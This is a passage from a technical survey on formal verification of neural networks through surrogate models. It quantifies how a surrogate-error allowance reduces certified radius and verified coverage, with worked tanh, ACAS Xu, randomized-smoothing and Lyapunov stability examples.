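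Other work applies surrogates to different parts of the loop. Shao, Wang and Xiang (2023), in *Accelerating Safety Verification of Neural Network Dynamical Systems*, compress a network that models a magnetic levitation system. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a surrogate for a camera, whose error enters through the image at every step. Earlier camera surrogates had random inputs with no physical meaning, and the wide bounds on these inputs made the reachable sets grow very large. The 2025 paper tightens the sets by splitting the starting states along the variable that most affects the controller's actions.

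*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, analyses the loop without a surrogate. It treats the machine and the controller as one function, bounds its output over a box of states, and uses the result as the starting set for the next step. This method needs no τ, but the bounds are approximate and can become looser with every step. For a smooth controller, a surrogate is useful here only if its reachable sets, after the allowance for τ, are tighter than these direct bounds or take less computation.

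## How much certified radius is lost

The certified radius is the largest perturbation size for which we can prove that the classification doesn't change. A stricter property usually stops holding at a smaller perturbation, so verifying through a surrogate reduces the certified radius. How much is lost depends on τ, how fast the margin falls as the perturbation grows, and the direction in which the surrogate errs.

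### The radius as a crossing point

For a nominal input and a radius r, let Φ_f(r) and Φ_g(r) be the worst-case margins over all inputs within distance r, and let τ(r) be an output-gap bound for the same region. The true radius R_f is the point where Φ_f(r) reaches zero. The radius obtained through the surrogate, R, is the largest r with

Φ_g(r) > 2τ(r)

(Strictly, R is a limit. The condition holds for every r below R, and at R itself the two sides are equal.)

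A larger region contains every input of a smaller one, so Φ_g(r) can only fall as r grows, and the smallest valid τ(r) can only rise. The condition therefore holds up to one crossing point and fails beyond it. *Adaptive Certified Training* (2023) defines the radius in a similar way for margins that come from interval arithmetic. It proves that these margins change continuously and in one direction as the radius grows, provided the activation functions are monotone, as ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid are. (GELU isn't, because of its dip.)

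With a single crossing point, we can find R by bisection. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with controlled sensitivity, mentions this use of complete verifiers. We start with the interval from 0 to a radius at which an attack changes the class f predicts. We then query the midpoint, keeping the upper half if the proof succeeds and the lower half if it doesn't. Ten queries shrink the interval by a factor of 1,024.

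How much τ grows with r varies a lot. In the tanh example, the nominal input is 1 and the surrogate has corners at the integers. The two networks agree at the nominal input, so the smallest valid τ(0) is 0. The smallest valid τ(r) rises to 0.031 at r = 0.1 and 0.064 at r = 0.25. From about r = 0.47 it stays at 0.082, because the region then contains the point where the gap is largest.

In a deep network, a larger input region also widens the range of pre-activations at every neuron. Suppose the surrogate spreads a fixed number of straight pieces over that range. Doubling the range doubles the width of each piece, which quadruples the error bound if the sharpest bend in the range stays the same. (A surrogate built this way changes with r, so there may be more than one crossing point, but each successful proof is still valid.)

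Murray's rounding bound also grows slightly with the radius, because its recursion starts from the length of the input vector plus the perturbation radius. For CIFAR-10 this sum averages 29.2, of which the radius is 0.141, so covering the whole region instead of only the nominal input raises the worst-case bound by less than half a percent.

The growth of τ with r matters when we must use one τ for a whole search. Let Φ_g(r) = 1.5 − r and τ(r) = 0.05 + 0.1r. Solving Φ_g(r) = 2τ(r), or 1.5 − r = 0.1 + 0.2r, gives R ≈ 1.17. If we compute τ only once, for the region of radius 1.5, we get τ = 0.2 and a certified radius of 1.1. Recomputing τ for radius 1.2 gives τ = 0.17 and a certified radius of 1.16, which recovers most of the difference.

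### From margin to radius

Suppose that Φ_f falls at a rate v per unit of radius as r approaches R_f. At r = R, the surrogate's margin is 2τ. The original's margin can differ from that by at most 2τ, so Φ_f(R) lies between 0 and 4τ. At rate v, it takes a distance of Φ_f(R)/v for this margin to run out, and therefore

0 ≤ R_f − R ≤ 4τ/v

In this example, the original network's margin is 1 at the nominal input and falls by 2 per unit of radius, so R_f = 0.5. The value of τ is 0.05.

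| Margin of g | Radius of g without the allowance | Radius with the allowance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal to that of f | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 (2τ/v) |
| 2τ lower | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.10 (4τ/v) |
| 2τ higher | 0.55 (false for f) | 0.50 | 0 |

The allowance shortens the surrogate's own radius by 0.05 in every row. If g underestimates the margin, its radius was already too short, and the allowance shortens it further. If g overestimates the margin by the full 2τ, the allowance removes exactly the excess radius.

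The limit of 4τ/v is rigorous if v is the slowest rate at which Φ_f falls anywhere between R and R_f. Using the average rate from the nominal input outwards can be misleading, because margins often flatten. For instance, suppose both networks have the margin (1 − r)², which reaches zero at r = 1 with slope zero. The radius is 0.8 with 2τ = 0.04 and 0.9 with 2τ = 0.01. Dividing τ by four therefore only halves the loss, from 0.2 to 0.1, whereas with a constant slope it would quarter the loss.

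A plateau in Φ_g makes the certified radius very sensitive to τ. If Φ_g stays at 0.19 from r = 0.2 to r = 0.8, the radius is less than 0.2 when 2τ = 0.20 and more than 0.8 when 2τ = 0.18.

### Why slowly falling margins lose more

Two networks with the same true radius of 0.5 can lose different amounts of certified radius. Suppose the first has a margin of 10 at the nominal input, which falls by 20 per unit of radius, while the second has a margin of 0.1, which falls by 0.2 per unit. With τ = 0.01 and surrogates whose worst-case margins match the originals', the first network loses 0.001 of radius and the second loses 0.1, a fifth of the total.

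Networks designed for robustness tend to resemble the second one. Brau and colleagues describe networks with a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of 1, whose margin falls by at most √2 per unit of distance. They point out that a standard network may start with a much larger margin and lose it within a far smaller distance.

This comparison holds τ fixed, which is somewhat unfair to robust networks. Layers that don't amplify changes in the input don't amplify activation errors either, so the same error at each neuron usually leads to a smaller τ. τ also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying the last layer by ten multiplies the margin, v and τ by ten, but leaves the loss of radius unchanged. It's therefore better to compare networks by the ratio τ/v, which is a distance in input space.

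If the margin falls at a constant rate v from m at the nominal input, then R_f = m/v. A surrogate with the same margin loses a fraction 2τ/m of that radius, regardless of v. The three-layer network from the earlier recursion example had τ = 0.3615, so an input with a margin of 5 would lose about 14% of its radius, and an input with a margin of 1 would lose about 72%. Inputs with a margin of 0.723 or less would have no certified radius.

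### The tanh example

For r up to 1, the region around the nominal input x = 1 stays inside [0, 2], where τ = 0.0962 is valid. The margin of g is smallest at the left end, x = 1 − r, so

Φ_g(r) = 2p(1 − r) = 1.5232·(1 − r)

The required margin is 2τ ≈ 0.1925. Solving 1.5232(1 − r) = 0.1925 gives 1 − r ≈ 0.126, so the radius obtained through the surrogate is about 0.874, compared with a true radius of 1.

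The margin of f, 2tanh(1 − r), falls at a rate of about 2 near its crossing point. The estimate 2τ/v therefore predicts a loss of 0.096, and the limit 4τ/v is about 0.19. The actual loss of 0.126 lies in between because p is below the tanh curve for these inputs. At r = 0.874, f has a margin of 0.251. The required margin accounts for 0.1925 of this, and the surrogate underestimates the margin by the remaining 0.059.

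Adding corners helps quickly.

| Spacing of the corners | Required margin 2τ | Certified radius | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1925 | 0.874 | 0.126 |
| 0.5 | 0.0481 | 0.974 | 0.026 |
| 0.25 | 0.0120 | 0.994 | 0.006 |

Each halving of the spacing between corners divides the loss in certified radius by slightly more than four, because τ falls by a factor of four and the surrogate's slope near zero also gets closer to that of tanh. A sharper gap analysis would help less, since with corners at the integers, even the smallest valid τ, 0.082, gives a radius of only 0.893.

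Moving the corners to −0.75, 0.25 and 1.25 also changes the result. The surrogate then overstates the margin near zero, so its radius without an allowance would be 1.028, which does not hold for f. With the allowance, the radius is 0.919. The loss is 0.081 instead of 0.126 because the surrogate errs in the property's favour.

### Lipschitz certificates

A Lipschitz certificate skips the search over the region. Let m be the margin of g at the nominal input, and let K be a proved limit on how fast that margin can change. At distance r the margin is at least m − K·r, so g keeps its class for every r below m/K. For the original, the margin of g has to stay above 2τ, and the radius becomes

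(m − 2τ)/K

The certified radius shrinks by exactly 2τ/K. The margin m should come from running g, even though f is just as easy to run at a single input. Starting from the margin of f means switching from f to g at the nominal input and back to f at the perturbed one, which raises the loss to 4τ/K.

K often comes from a Lipschitz constant L for the whole score vector. Brau and colleagues give the certificate for any p-norm as m/(2^(1/q)·L), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. An output gap of τ in the same norm requires a margin of 2^(1/q)·τ, so the factor cancels from the loss:

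R = m/(2^(1/q)·L) − τ/L

If L = 1, an output gap of 0.1 costs 0.1 of input radius in every p-norm.

A certificate of this kind may not need a surrogate. L is usually bounded by multiplying the norms of the layers, which works for both tanh and ReLU because neither has a slope above 1. The surrogate gives a larger certified radius only if its K is enough smaller than the original network's bound to offset the 2τ. For a piecewise-linear network, K can be the steepest slope of any piece that the region touches. In the tanh example, this K is 1.5232, and the certified radius is (1.5232 − 0.1925)/1.5232 ≈ 0.874, as before, because the margin of g falls at a constant rate. The margin of f can fall at a rate of up to 2, so a direct certificate with K = 2 gives only 1.5232/2 ≈ 0.762.

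Murray's experiments give a rough estimate of how much radius is lost to an allowance in practice, although the networks use ReLU and the allowance covers float32 rounding instead of surrogate error. Murray divides the average rounding allowance by the average of K·ε, where ε is the standard radius for the test set. Since the allowance divided by K is the lost radius, this ratio is roughly the lost radius as a share of ε. It is 0.08 for EMNIST-ByClass, or about 0.024 at a standard radius of 0.3, and 1.09 for CIFAR-10, or about 0.15 at a standard radius of 0.141. A typical CIFAR-10 image therefore needs a radius of about 0.29 in real arithmetic before Murray's worst-case check certifies it at 0.141.

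### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is a statistical way to certify large networks. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs a base classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the winning class has a probability of at least p > 1/2 under the noise, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer within a Euclidean radius of

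σ·z(p)

where z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, with z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) ≈ 1. Sampling gives a lower confidence bound on p, and this can take 100,000 runs of the network per image.

In *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023) transfer such a certificate from one base classifier to a similar one. In their experiments, they certify a full-precision network and then transfer the certificate to a pruned copy or to a quantised copy, which stores its weights with fewer bits. The theorem also works in the other direction, with the compressed network as the surrogate.

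Let ζ be an upper bound on the probability that the two base classifiers give different classes for the same noisy input. The second classifier can miss the winning class only if the first one misses it or the two disagree. The probability of that is at most (1 − p) + ζ, so the second classifier gives the winning class with a probability of at least p − ζ. If this is above 1/2, its smoothed version has a certified radius of

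σ·z(p − ζ)

This resembles subtracting 2τ from a margin, but ζ only has to hold for noise around the nominal input. Once we know the second classifier's winning probability under that noise, the smoothing theorem applies to that classifier directly and covers the surrounding region. So ζ doesn't grow with the radius, whereas τ(r) can.

The same ζ costs more radius when p is close to 1. For σ = 1 and ζ = 0.01:

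| p | Radius z(p) | Radius z(p − 0.01) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.253 | 0.228 | 0.026 |
| 0.80 | 0.842 | 0.806 | 0.035 |
| 0.95 | 1.645 | 1.555 | 0.090 |
| 0.99 | 2.326 | 2.054 | 0.273 |
| 0.999 | 3.090 | 2.290 | 0.800 |

When the probability p is near 1, a tiny change in p corresponds to a large change in the radius. Ugare and colleagues therefore stop using ζ when p exceeds a threshold (0.99 for CIFAR-10 and 0.995 for the larger image set ImageNet) and sample the second classifier directly.

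The method saves time because probabilities near 0 take fewer samples to estimate. For an error of half a percentage point at 99% confidence, it takes 41,500 samples if the true probability is 0.05 and 216,900 if it is 0.5. The algorithm also reuses the noise from the first certification, so it only needs to run the second network. In tests with σ = 1, rounding weights to 8-bit integers gave an average ζ of 0.009 for a 110-layer CIFAR-10 network and 0.006 for a 50-layer ImageNet network. These averages came from 1,000 samples per image, which is too few to prove a bound much below 0.007 even if the networks' predictions never differ.

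For 500 CIFAR-10 images, the transfer reached the same average certified radius as certification from scratch in 0.71 hours instead of 2.91, a 4.1-fold speedup. The speedup was smaller on ImageNet, where the transfer took 22.45 hours instead of 27.82 to reach an average radius of 0.875. Heavier compression could cancel the speedup. With 20% of the ImageNet network's weights pruned, ζ was between 0.07 and 0.09, and the transfer was slower than certification from scratch at two of the three noise levels.

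These comparisons fix the radius and measure the time, so they don't show how much radius is lost in the transfer. Ugare and colleagues came closer to measuring this on a 20-layer CIFAR-10 network, where they gave both methods increasing sample budgets. The transfer reached a larger average radius with budgets up to 70% of the samples used in the first certification. At 75% and above, certification from scratch reached a larger average radius, which the transfer could not match because it always subtracts ζ.

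*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) removes the sampling at deployment. It trains a surrogate that takes the clean image and predicts the winning class's probability under noise. To allow for the surrogate's errors, it subtracts a single offset from every prediction, then computes the radius with the same formula. The offset is a high quantile of the differences between predictions and sampled lower bounds on a separate set of images.

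On four image sets, the share of images with a correct class and a positive radius was 0.19 to 0.84 percentage points lower than with 10,000 samples per image. The average radius agreed to two decimals for images with p between 0.5 and 0.75, but that is the range where an offset reduces the radius least. The guarantee is much weaker than one based on a proved τ. In the main comparison, the lower bound on the probability had up to a 25% chance of failing, and Park and colleagues allowed the sampling methods the same failure rate. The calculation assumes that the deployed images resemble the calibration images.

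Xu and Singh (2025), in *Compression Aware Certified Training*, avoid the transfer differently. They train a network together with its compressed copies so that each copy can be certified on its own at a chosen radius.

### Measured losses for smooth networks

None of the studies cited here measures how much certified radius a smooth network loses through a piecewise-linear surrogate. The closest experiment on a smooth network is by Li and colleagues, who verified a sigmoid classifier for handwritten digits at radii from 0.02 to 0.18. But their step-function method uses no surrogate, and they reported how many of 100 images received a definite verdict at each radius rather than certified radii. Ugare and colleagues and Park and colleagues report certified radii, but only for statistical certificates.

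The measurement would be simple. For each test input, bisection gives R, and an attack on f gives a radius at which the class changes, which is an upper bound on R_f. The difference between the two radii is an upper bound on the loss. Repeating the bisection without the allowance, on a verifier that is complete for g, would show how much of that difference comes from the 2τ and how much from the surrogate's own error.

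## How much verified coverage is lost

Verified coverage is the share of inputs, regions or networks in a test set for which we can prove the property, whereas the certified radius describes a single input. At a fixed perturbation radius, the stricter property either leaves a case's result unchanged or makes a provable case unprovable, so the coverage loss depends on how many cases have small positive margins.

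### Small positive margins

The table gives invented worst-case margins for two classifiers on ten images each. Each classifier is robust on eight of its images. Suppose each surrogate has the same worst-case margins as its original, so we can certify an image if its margin exceeds 2τ.

| Classifier | Worst-case margins | Images certified, τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.8, −0.3, 0.06, 0.15, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
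| B | −0.8, −0.3, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 1.9, 2.2, 2.6, 3.1, 3.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

With τ = 0.5, A loses six of its eight robust images and B loses none.

Real surrogates have somewhat different margins from their originals. At τ = 0.2, A keeps only three images if the surrogate understates every margin by 2τ, and all eight if it overstates every margin by 2τ. Since Φ_g is never below Φ_f − 2τ, a verifier that is complete for g can lose only robust images with Φ_f of 4τ or less. The coverage loss is therefore at most the share of images with margins between 0 and 4τ.

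An experiment by Li and colleagues shows a similar pattern without a surrogate. They ran several verifiers on a small ReLU classifier for make_moons, a toy data set of points in two interlocking crescents. One of them, AI2, overestimates the set of possible outputs, so it needs some spare margin to complete a proof. The table compares AI2 with an exact verifier on 100 test points.

| Perturbation radius | Certified, exact | Certified, AI2 | Lost |
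|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 97 | 95 | 2 |
| 0.30 | 92 | 89 | 3 |
| 0.35 | 85 | 70 | 15 |
| 0.40 | 69 | 46 | 23 |
| 0.45 | 49 | 30 | 19 |
| 0.50 | 36 | 25 | 11 |

The loss is largest at radii where many points are about to stop being robust. Their small margins may not be the only cause, because AI2's overestimate probably also grows with the radius. Beyond 0.40 the number of lost points falls, but only because fewer robust points are left. AI2 still fails to verify 39% of the robust points at 0.45 and 31% at 0.50. The coverage loss at one radius is therefore weak evidence of the loss at other radii.

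### Bounds on certified accuracy

The true certified accuracy of f is the share of test inputs on which its worst-case margin is positive. Li and colleagues bound it using only the surrogate's margin bounds, L_g and U_g:

lower bound = share of inputs with L_g > 2τ

upper bound = 1 − share of inputs with U_g ≤ −2τ

The lower bound is the share of inputs that the surrogate certifies, and the upper bound is the share that it doesn't refute. The gap between them is therefore the share of inconclusive inputs.

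The share of inconclusive inputs is larger than the coverage loss, because some inconclusive inputs are non-robust. For classifier A with τ = 0.2 and identical margins, the surrogate certifies five images and refutes one, which has margin −0.8. The share of robust images is therefore between 50% and 90%, and the true value is 80%. Of the four inconclusive images, three are robust and one is not.

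We can measure how much the allowance contributes to the distance between the bounds by counting the inputs with 0 < L_g ≤ 2τ. The verifier has proved g robust on these inputs, and only the allowance prevents the result from carrying over to f.

Raising the lower bound requires more proofs, but an attack on f can lower the upper bound without using the surrogate, since every successful attack proves that an input is not robust. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) uses the number of instances for which projected gradient descent, a standard attack, finds no counterexample as an upper bound on the number that any verifier could prove. For classifier A, a successful attack on the image with margin −0.3 would lower the upper bound from 90% to the true 80%.

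The formulas also work with a separate τ for each input, which is better than using the largest τ for all inputs. The drop in the lower bound can vary widely between test sets, as it did with Murray's allowance for rounding.

### The collision-avoidance experiment

Xiang and Shao measured coverage on the neural version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses 45 networks, each with five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons. For 27 of them, Xiang and Shao trained surrogates with two hidden layers of 10 ReLU neurons, which cuts the hidden neurons in each network from 300 to 20. Since the originals and the surrogates are all piecewise linear, the experiment tests the safety margin but not the replacement of smooth activations.

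Property φ3 covers an intruder directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The network recommends the action with the lowest score, which must never be "clear of conflict" in this situation. For each pair of networks, Xiang and Shao used a merged network that outputs the difference between the two to compute a bound τ on the gap, then enlarged the unsafe set by τ. If τ is a maximum-norm bound, the surrogate's "clear of conflict" score has to be more than 2τ above the lowest of the other four scores.

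Direct verification found 24 of the original networks safe and three unsafe. The surrogates certified 18 of the 24 safe ones, or 75%.

| Original network | Result through the surrogate | Number | Gap bounds | Direct verification (total) | Surrogate verification (total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | certified | 18 | 0.0013 to 0.0254 | 446.0 s | 7.2 s |
| Safe | undecided | 6 | 0.0369 to 0.1838 | 1,783.2 s | 4.2 s |
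| Unsafe | undecided | 3 | 0.0018 to 0.0067 | 9.1 s | 1.7 s |

Every safe network with a gap bound of 0.0254 or less passed, and every one with a bound of 0.0369 or more failed. Xiang and Shao attribute the undecided results mainly to gap bounds that are too large, which seems plausible for the six safe networks. But a large gap bound can also indicate a poor surrogate, which might violate φ3 even without the enlargement. Verifying the six surrogates against the original unsafe set would have settled this in a few seconds.

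If 0.0254 is roughly the largest bound that φ3 can tolerate, one of the six networks needs its bound cut by only about a third, while the worst needs a sevenfold reduction. The threshold may differ between networks because each has its own slack.

The three unsafe networks have small gap bounds and are undecided for a different reason. A valid method can't certify them, and Xiang and Shao's procedure can't prove a network unsafe. With gaps this small, running the original network on a counterexample from its surrogate might well have exposed the violation.

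### Total time, including rechecks

Directly verifying all 27 original networks took about 2,238 seconds, and verifying the surrogates took about 13, which is 171 times faster. But the surrogate checks left nine networks undecided. Rechecking those directly takes another 1,792 seconds, for a total of about 1,805. This is 433 seconds, or 19%, less than verifying all the originals directly.

The surrogates settled two thirds of the networks but saved only a fifth of the time because they succeeded on the networks that were quick to verify directly. Direct verification took 25 seconds on average for the 18 certified networks and 297 seconds for the six safe ones that the surrogates missed. A likely explanation is that a network with many linear pieces in the region is both slow to verify exactly and hard to imitate with 20 neurons.

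The general formula is

time saved = direct time for the settled cases − time for all surrogates − time for the gap bounds

Here the first two terms are 446 and 13 seconds. Xiang and Shao's table doesn't list the third. If the gap bounds took more than 16 seconds per network on average, the surrogates saved no time on this property.

Computing the merged network's exact reachable set may well have taken longer than computing the original network's, which averaged 83 seconds. It should take at least as long over the same inputs, because the merged network contains the entire original. A faster approximate analysis would probably give a larger τ and certify fewer networks.

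Reusing the bounds could make up for the extra time. If they took 83 seconds per network and each further property saved another 433 seconds, reuse would make up for it on the sixth property, assuming the same τ holds on the input regions of all six. Schwartz and colleagues make a similar point about piecewise-linear surrogates for networks with learned activation functions. Building a surrogate can take significant time compared with a single query, especially for small networks, but it can be reused for robustness checks on many test inputs.

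A surrogate can also increase coverage if direct verification has a time limit. With a limit of 60 seconds per network, direct verification would have settled 19 of the 27 ACAS Xu networks, and the surrogates would have added three. With a limit of 100 seconds, direct verification would have settled 22, and the surrogates would have added none because they left the other five undecided.

One can improve the surrogate instead of returning to the original network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes this approach for simplified networks whose outputs are guaranteed to cover those of the original. If the simplified network produces a spurious counterexample, the tool replaces it with a larger, more precise one, repeating until it settles the query. In the ACAS Xu experiment, surrogates with 50 or 100 neurons might have recovered some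 of the six lost networks in less time than direct verification. But each new surrogate would need a new gap bound, so the recheck might not be any faster.

### Evidence from smooth networks

Recent work on smooth networks measures gap bounds and direct coverage separately. In *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026) replace activation functions with polynomials so that a network can process encrypted data. They prove maximum-norm bounds on the resulting output gap, including for classifiers with GELU activations. The polynomial surrogates are not piecewise linear, and the paper does not count verified properties, but the bounds show how large the required margin 2τ would be.

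The last column of the table gives the difference between the highest and lowest scores that the original network produced on the data, which is an upper bound on any margin on that data.

| GELU network | Polynomial degree | τ | Required margin 2τ | Span of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers of 256 | 119 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 43.9 |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 256 | 119 | 0.046 | 0.092 | 57.0 |
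| CIFAR-10, smaller | 119 | 26.98 | 53.96 | 31.1 |
| CIFAR-10, smaller | 247 | 0.93 | 1.86 | 31.1 |
| CIFAR-10, larger | 119 | 85.58 | 171.16 | 35.0 |
| CIFAR-10, larger | 247 | 18.64 | 37.28 | 35.0 |

On the MNIST networks, the allowance would barely reduce coverage unless unusually many margins were close to zero. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, even the better surrogate would require a margin larger than any the original network had on the data, so coverage would be practically zero. Yet this surrogate classifies 75.13% of the test images correctly, compared with 77.28% for the original. Similar accuracy therefore does not show that a surrogate will be useful for verification.

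These bounds cover every possible input, but a robustness query only needs τ for a small region around one image. Local bounds would be smaller, so coverage on CIFAR-10 could be much better than the table suggests. A higher polynomial degree can also reduce τ. Roughly doubling the degree divided τ by 29 on the smaller CIFAR-10 network.

Even with a small τ, a surrogate adds coverage only where direct verification of f fails, and direct methods are improving. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* introduces SLiR, which bounds smooth activations with straight lines. SLiR verified more instances than α-CROWN, an established bound-propagation method, including on networks with GELU, for which α-CROWN has specially designed bounds. A fair test of a surrogate would therefore count the instances that it certifies but the best direct verifier doesn't.

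Another response to low coverage is to weaken the guarantee. In *SimCert*, Li, Song and Li (2026) study compressed ReLU networks and argue that worst-case gap bounds are often too strict, because a single rare input can decide the result. They instead prove that the gap stays within a limit on at least a chosen share of the inputs.

In the paper's worked example, the input x is uniform on [−1, 1], and the difference between the networks lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40. The worst-case bound is 0.54. A limit of 0.5 is guaranteed only for x ≥ −0.556, or 78% of the inputs. The paper's general probability inequality guarantees only 23.6% here. Reducing the allowance by 7% therefore removes the guarantee for up to 22% of the inputs. An adversary could choose one of those inputs, so cases certified this way should not count towards verified coverage.

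## When the tightened property cannot be proved

When the verifier cannot prove the tightened property on g, the original network may still satisfy the untightened property. A better surrogate removes some of these proof failures, but others would occur with any surrogate.

### The band between 0 and 4τ

The worst-case margins of the two networks differ by at most 2τ, and a proof needs Φ_g > 2τ. If the verifier computes Φ_g exactly, the outcome depends on Φ_f as follows:

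- If Φ_f > 4τ, then Φ_g ≥ Φ_f − 2τ > 2τ, so the proof always succeeds.
- If 0 < Φ_f ≤ 4τ, the proof succeeds for some surrogates and fails for others with the same τ.
- If Φ_f ≤ 0, then Φ_g ≤ Φ_f + 2τ ≤ 2τ, so the proof always fails, as it should.

Half of the 4τ is the allowance itself. The other half covers a surrogate that understates the margin by the full 2τ.

In the tanh example, 2τ is about 0.192 and 4τ is about 0.385. The table compares the surrogate with corners at the integers to the one with corners at −0.75, 0.25, 1.25 and so on. Both have the same τ.

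| Inputs | Φ_f | Φ_g, corners at the integers | Φ_g, shifted corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.2, 1.8] | 0.395 | 0.305, proved | 0.402, proved |
| [0.1, 1.9] | 0.199 | 0.152, not proved | 0.226, proved |
| [0.05, 1.95] | 0.100 | 0.076, not proved | 0.138, not proved |
| [−0.02, 2.02] | −0.040 | −0.030, not proved | 0.015, not proved |

Only the first region has a margin above 4τ. In the second, the result depends on whether the surrogate happens to overstate the margin.

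An inexact verifier widens the band. If its lower bound can be up to 0.1 below Φ_g, we can count on a proof only when Φ_f exceeds 4τ + 0.1. Refutation has a matching band, since Φ_f ≤ −4τ guarantees Φ_g ≤ −2τ. With an exact verifier, every inconclusive result therefore means that Φ_f lies between −4τ and 4τ. For an enlarged unsafe set, the band for proofs covers clearances from 0 to 2τ. (In a feedback loop, the accumulated state error takes the place of τ, so this band can widen at every step.)

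### Failures visible before the verifier runs

If the surrogate's margin at the nominal input is not more than 2τ, the tightened property can't hold on any region around that input. In the tanh example with corners at the integers, the margin of g at x = 0.1 is 0.152, which is less than 2τ = 0.192. The proof therefore fails at every radius around x = 0.1, even though f keeps its class for any change smaller than 0.1. A single forward pass through g is enough to detect this problem.

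The failure at x = 0.1 comes partly from using one τ for all of [0, 2]. Near 0.1 the two networks differ by only about 0.024. With the smallest valid τ for each region, the same surrogate certifies a radius of about 0.053, roughly half the true radius.

The specification itself can also rule out a proof. If an output must stay in [a, b], the surrogate's output must stay in [a + τ, b − τ], which is empty when [a, b] is narrower than 2τ. When the width is exactly 2τ, a single point remains, and only a surrogate with constant output could satisfy the condition. An equality, such as "the two outputs always sum to 1", becomes unsatisfiable when tightened by any positive τ.

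With several linear constraints a_i·y ≤ b_i on the safe outputs, a small linear program finds the largest τ that leaves a non-empty set. It maximises t over y and t, subject to

a_i·y + t·‖a_i‖_q ≤ b_i for every i

where ‖a_i‖_q is the dual norm used for tightening a linear constraint. Suppose two outputs must be non-negative and sum to at most 1. In the maximum norm, the constraints are y₁ ≥ t, y₂ ≥ t and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 − 2t, so t can be at most 0.25. If τ is 0.3, no surrogate can pass.

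This check is worth doing first because the verifier's answer can be misleading. When the shrunken safe set is empty, every input is a counterexample to the tightened property, so the verifier will return one almost immediately, regardless of how either network behaves.

### Timeouts

A timeout also leaves the property of f undecided, and tightening can cause a timeout. Suppose Φ_g = 0.20. Branch-and-bound proves the original property on g once its lower bound exceeds 0, so the bound can be almost 0.20 below the true minimum. If 2τ = 0.19, the lower bound must exceed 0.19 to prove the tightened property. That puts it within 0.01 of the true minimum, which usually takes many more splits. The tightened property is true of g, so more time or a faster verifier may prove it.

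### Properties with no slack

Some properties hold with zero margin. In the tanh example, the first score is never lower than the second on [0, 2], but the two are equal at x = 0. g's scores are also equal there, while the tightened property requires the first to exceed the second by at least 2τ, so the proof fails for every positive τ.

The direction of the error can make this property provable without tightening it. On [0, 2], tanh is never below the surrogate p, so the first class's lead on f is at least its lead on g. It is therefore enough to prove that the lead on g is never negative, with no allowance for surrogate error. This works only if the surrogate never makes the lead on g larger than the lead on f, and is exact wherever the lead on f is zero.

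Exact ties are unlikely to arise by accident in a trained network, but some specifications always contain them. For example, a specification may require that an output never falls when an input rises. This compares the outputs at two inputs, which are equal when the inputs coincide. The most studied case is stability. A Lyapunov function V proves that a system settles at an equilibrium if V is zero there, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every trajectory that starts elsewhere. The system does not move at the equilibrium, so V's rate of decrease there is zero.

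For example, let the state follow dx/dt = −x + x³ and take V(x) = x². Then

dV/dt = 2x(−x + x³) = −2x² + 2x⁴

The derivative dV/dt is negative for 0 < |x| < 1 and zero at x = 0. If a surrogate's value for dV/dt can be wrong by up to τ = 0.02, the tightened condition is dV/dt < −0.02. Even a surrogate that matched dV/dt exactly would fail this condition for |x| up to about 0.1. Dividing τ by 100 shrinks this region only tenfold, because dV/dt is quadratic in x near 0.

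If the surrogate replaces a controller whose output adds directly to dx/dt, the error in dV/dt is at most 2|x|τ, which also vanishes at the equilibrium. The hole then extends only to about |x| = 0.02. It can't close completely, because a constant action error of 0.02 would make the state settle near 0.02 instead of 0.

Liu (2026) points out in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* that even a uniformly accurate approximation of a Lyapunov function and its derivatives may not preserve the decrease near the equilibrium. Solvers that work without a surrogate have a similar problem. According to *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), interval bounds near the equilibrium always contain zero, which blocks the proof. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026) describes apparent counterexamples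 arbitrarily close to the equilibrium.

One response is to exclude a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, as in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Policy Iteration* (2024). On its own, such a proof can't show that the state settles at the equilibrium once it is inside the excluded neighbourhood. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023) avoids the exclusion by using the mean value theorem. In the example, write the nonlinear part of the dynamics as h(x) = x³. To prove the decrease, it suffices that

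2x·h(x) ≤ r·x² for some r < 2

Both sides are zero at x = 0, so there is no slack there. But h(0) = 0, so |h(x)| is at most |x| times the steepest slope of h between 0 and x. It is therefore enough to show that 2|h′(x)| = 6x² ≤ r. At x = 0 this becomes 0 ≤ r, which has slack r. With r = 1.5, it holds for all |x| ≤ 0.5.

A surrogate can then cover the remaining region, 0.5 ≤ |x| ≤ 0.9. There dV/dt is below −0.30, so an exact verifier will succeed with any surrogate whose error in dV/dt is below 0.15.

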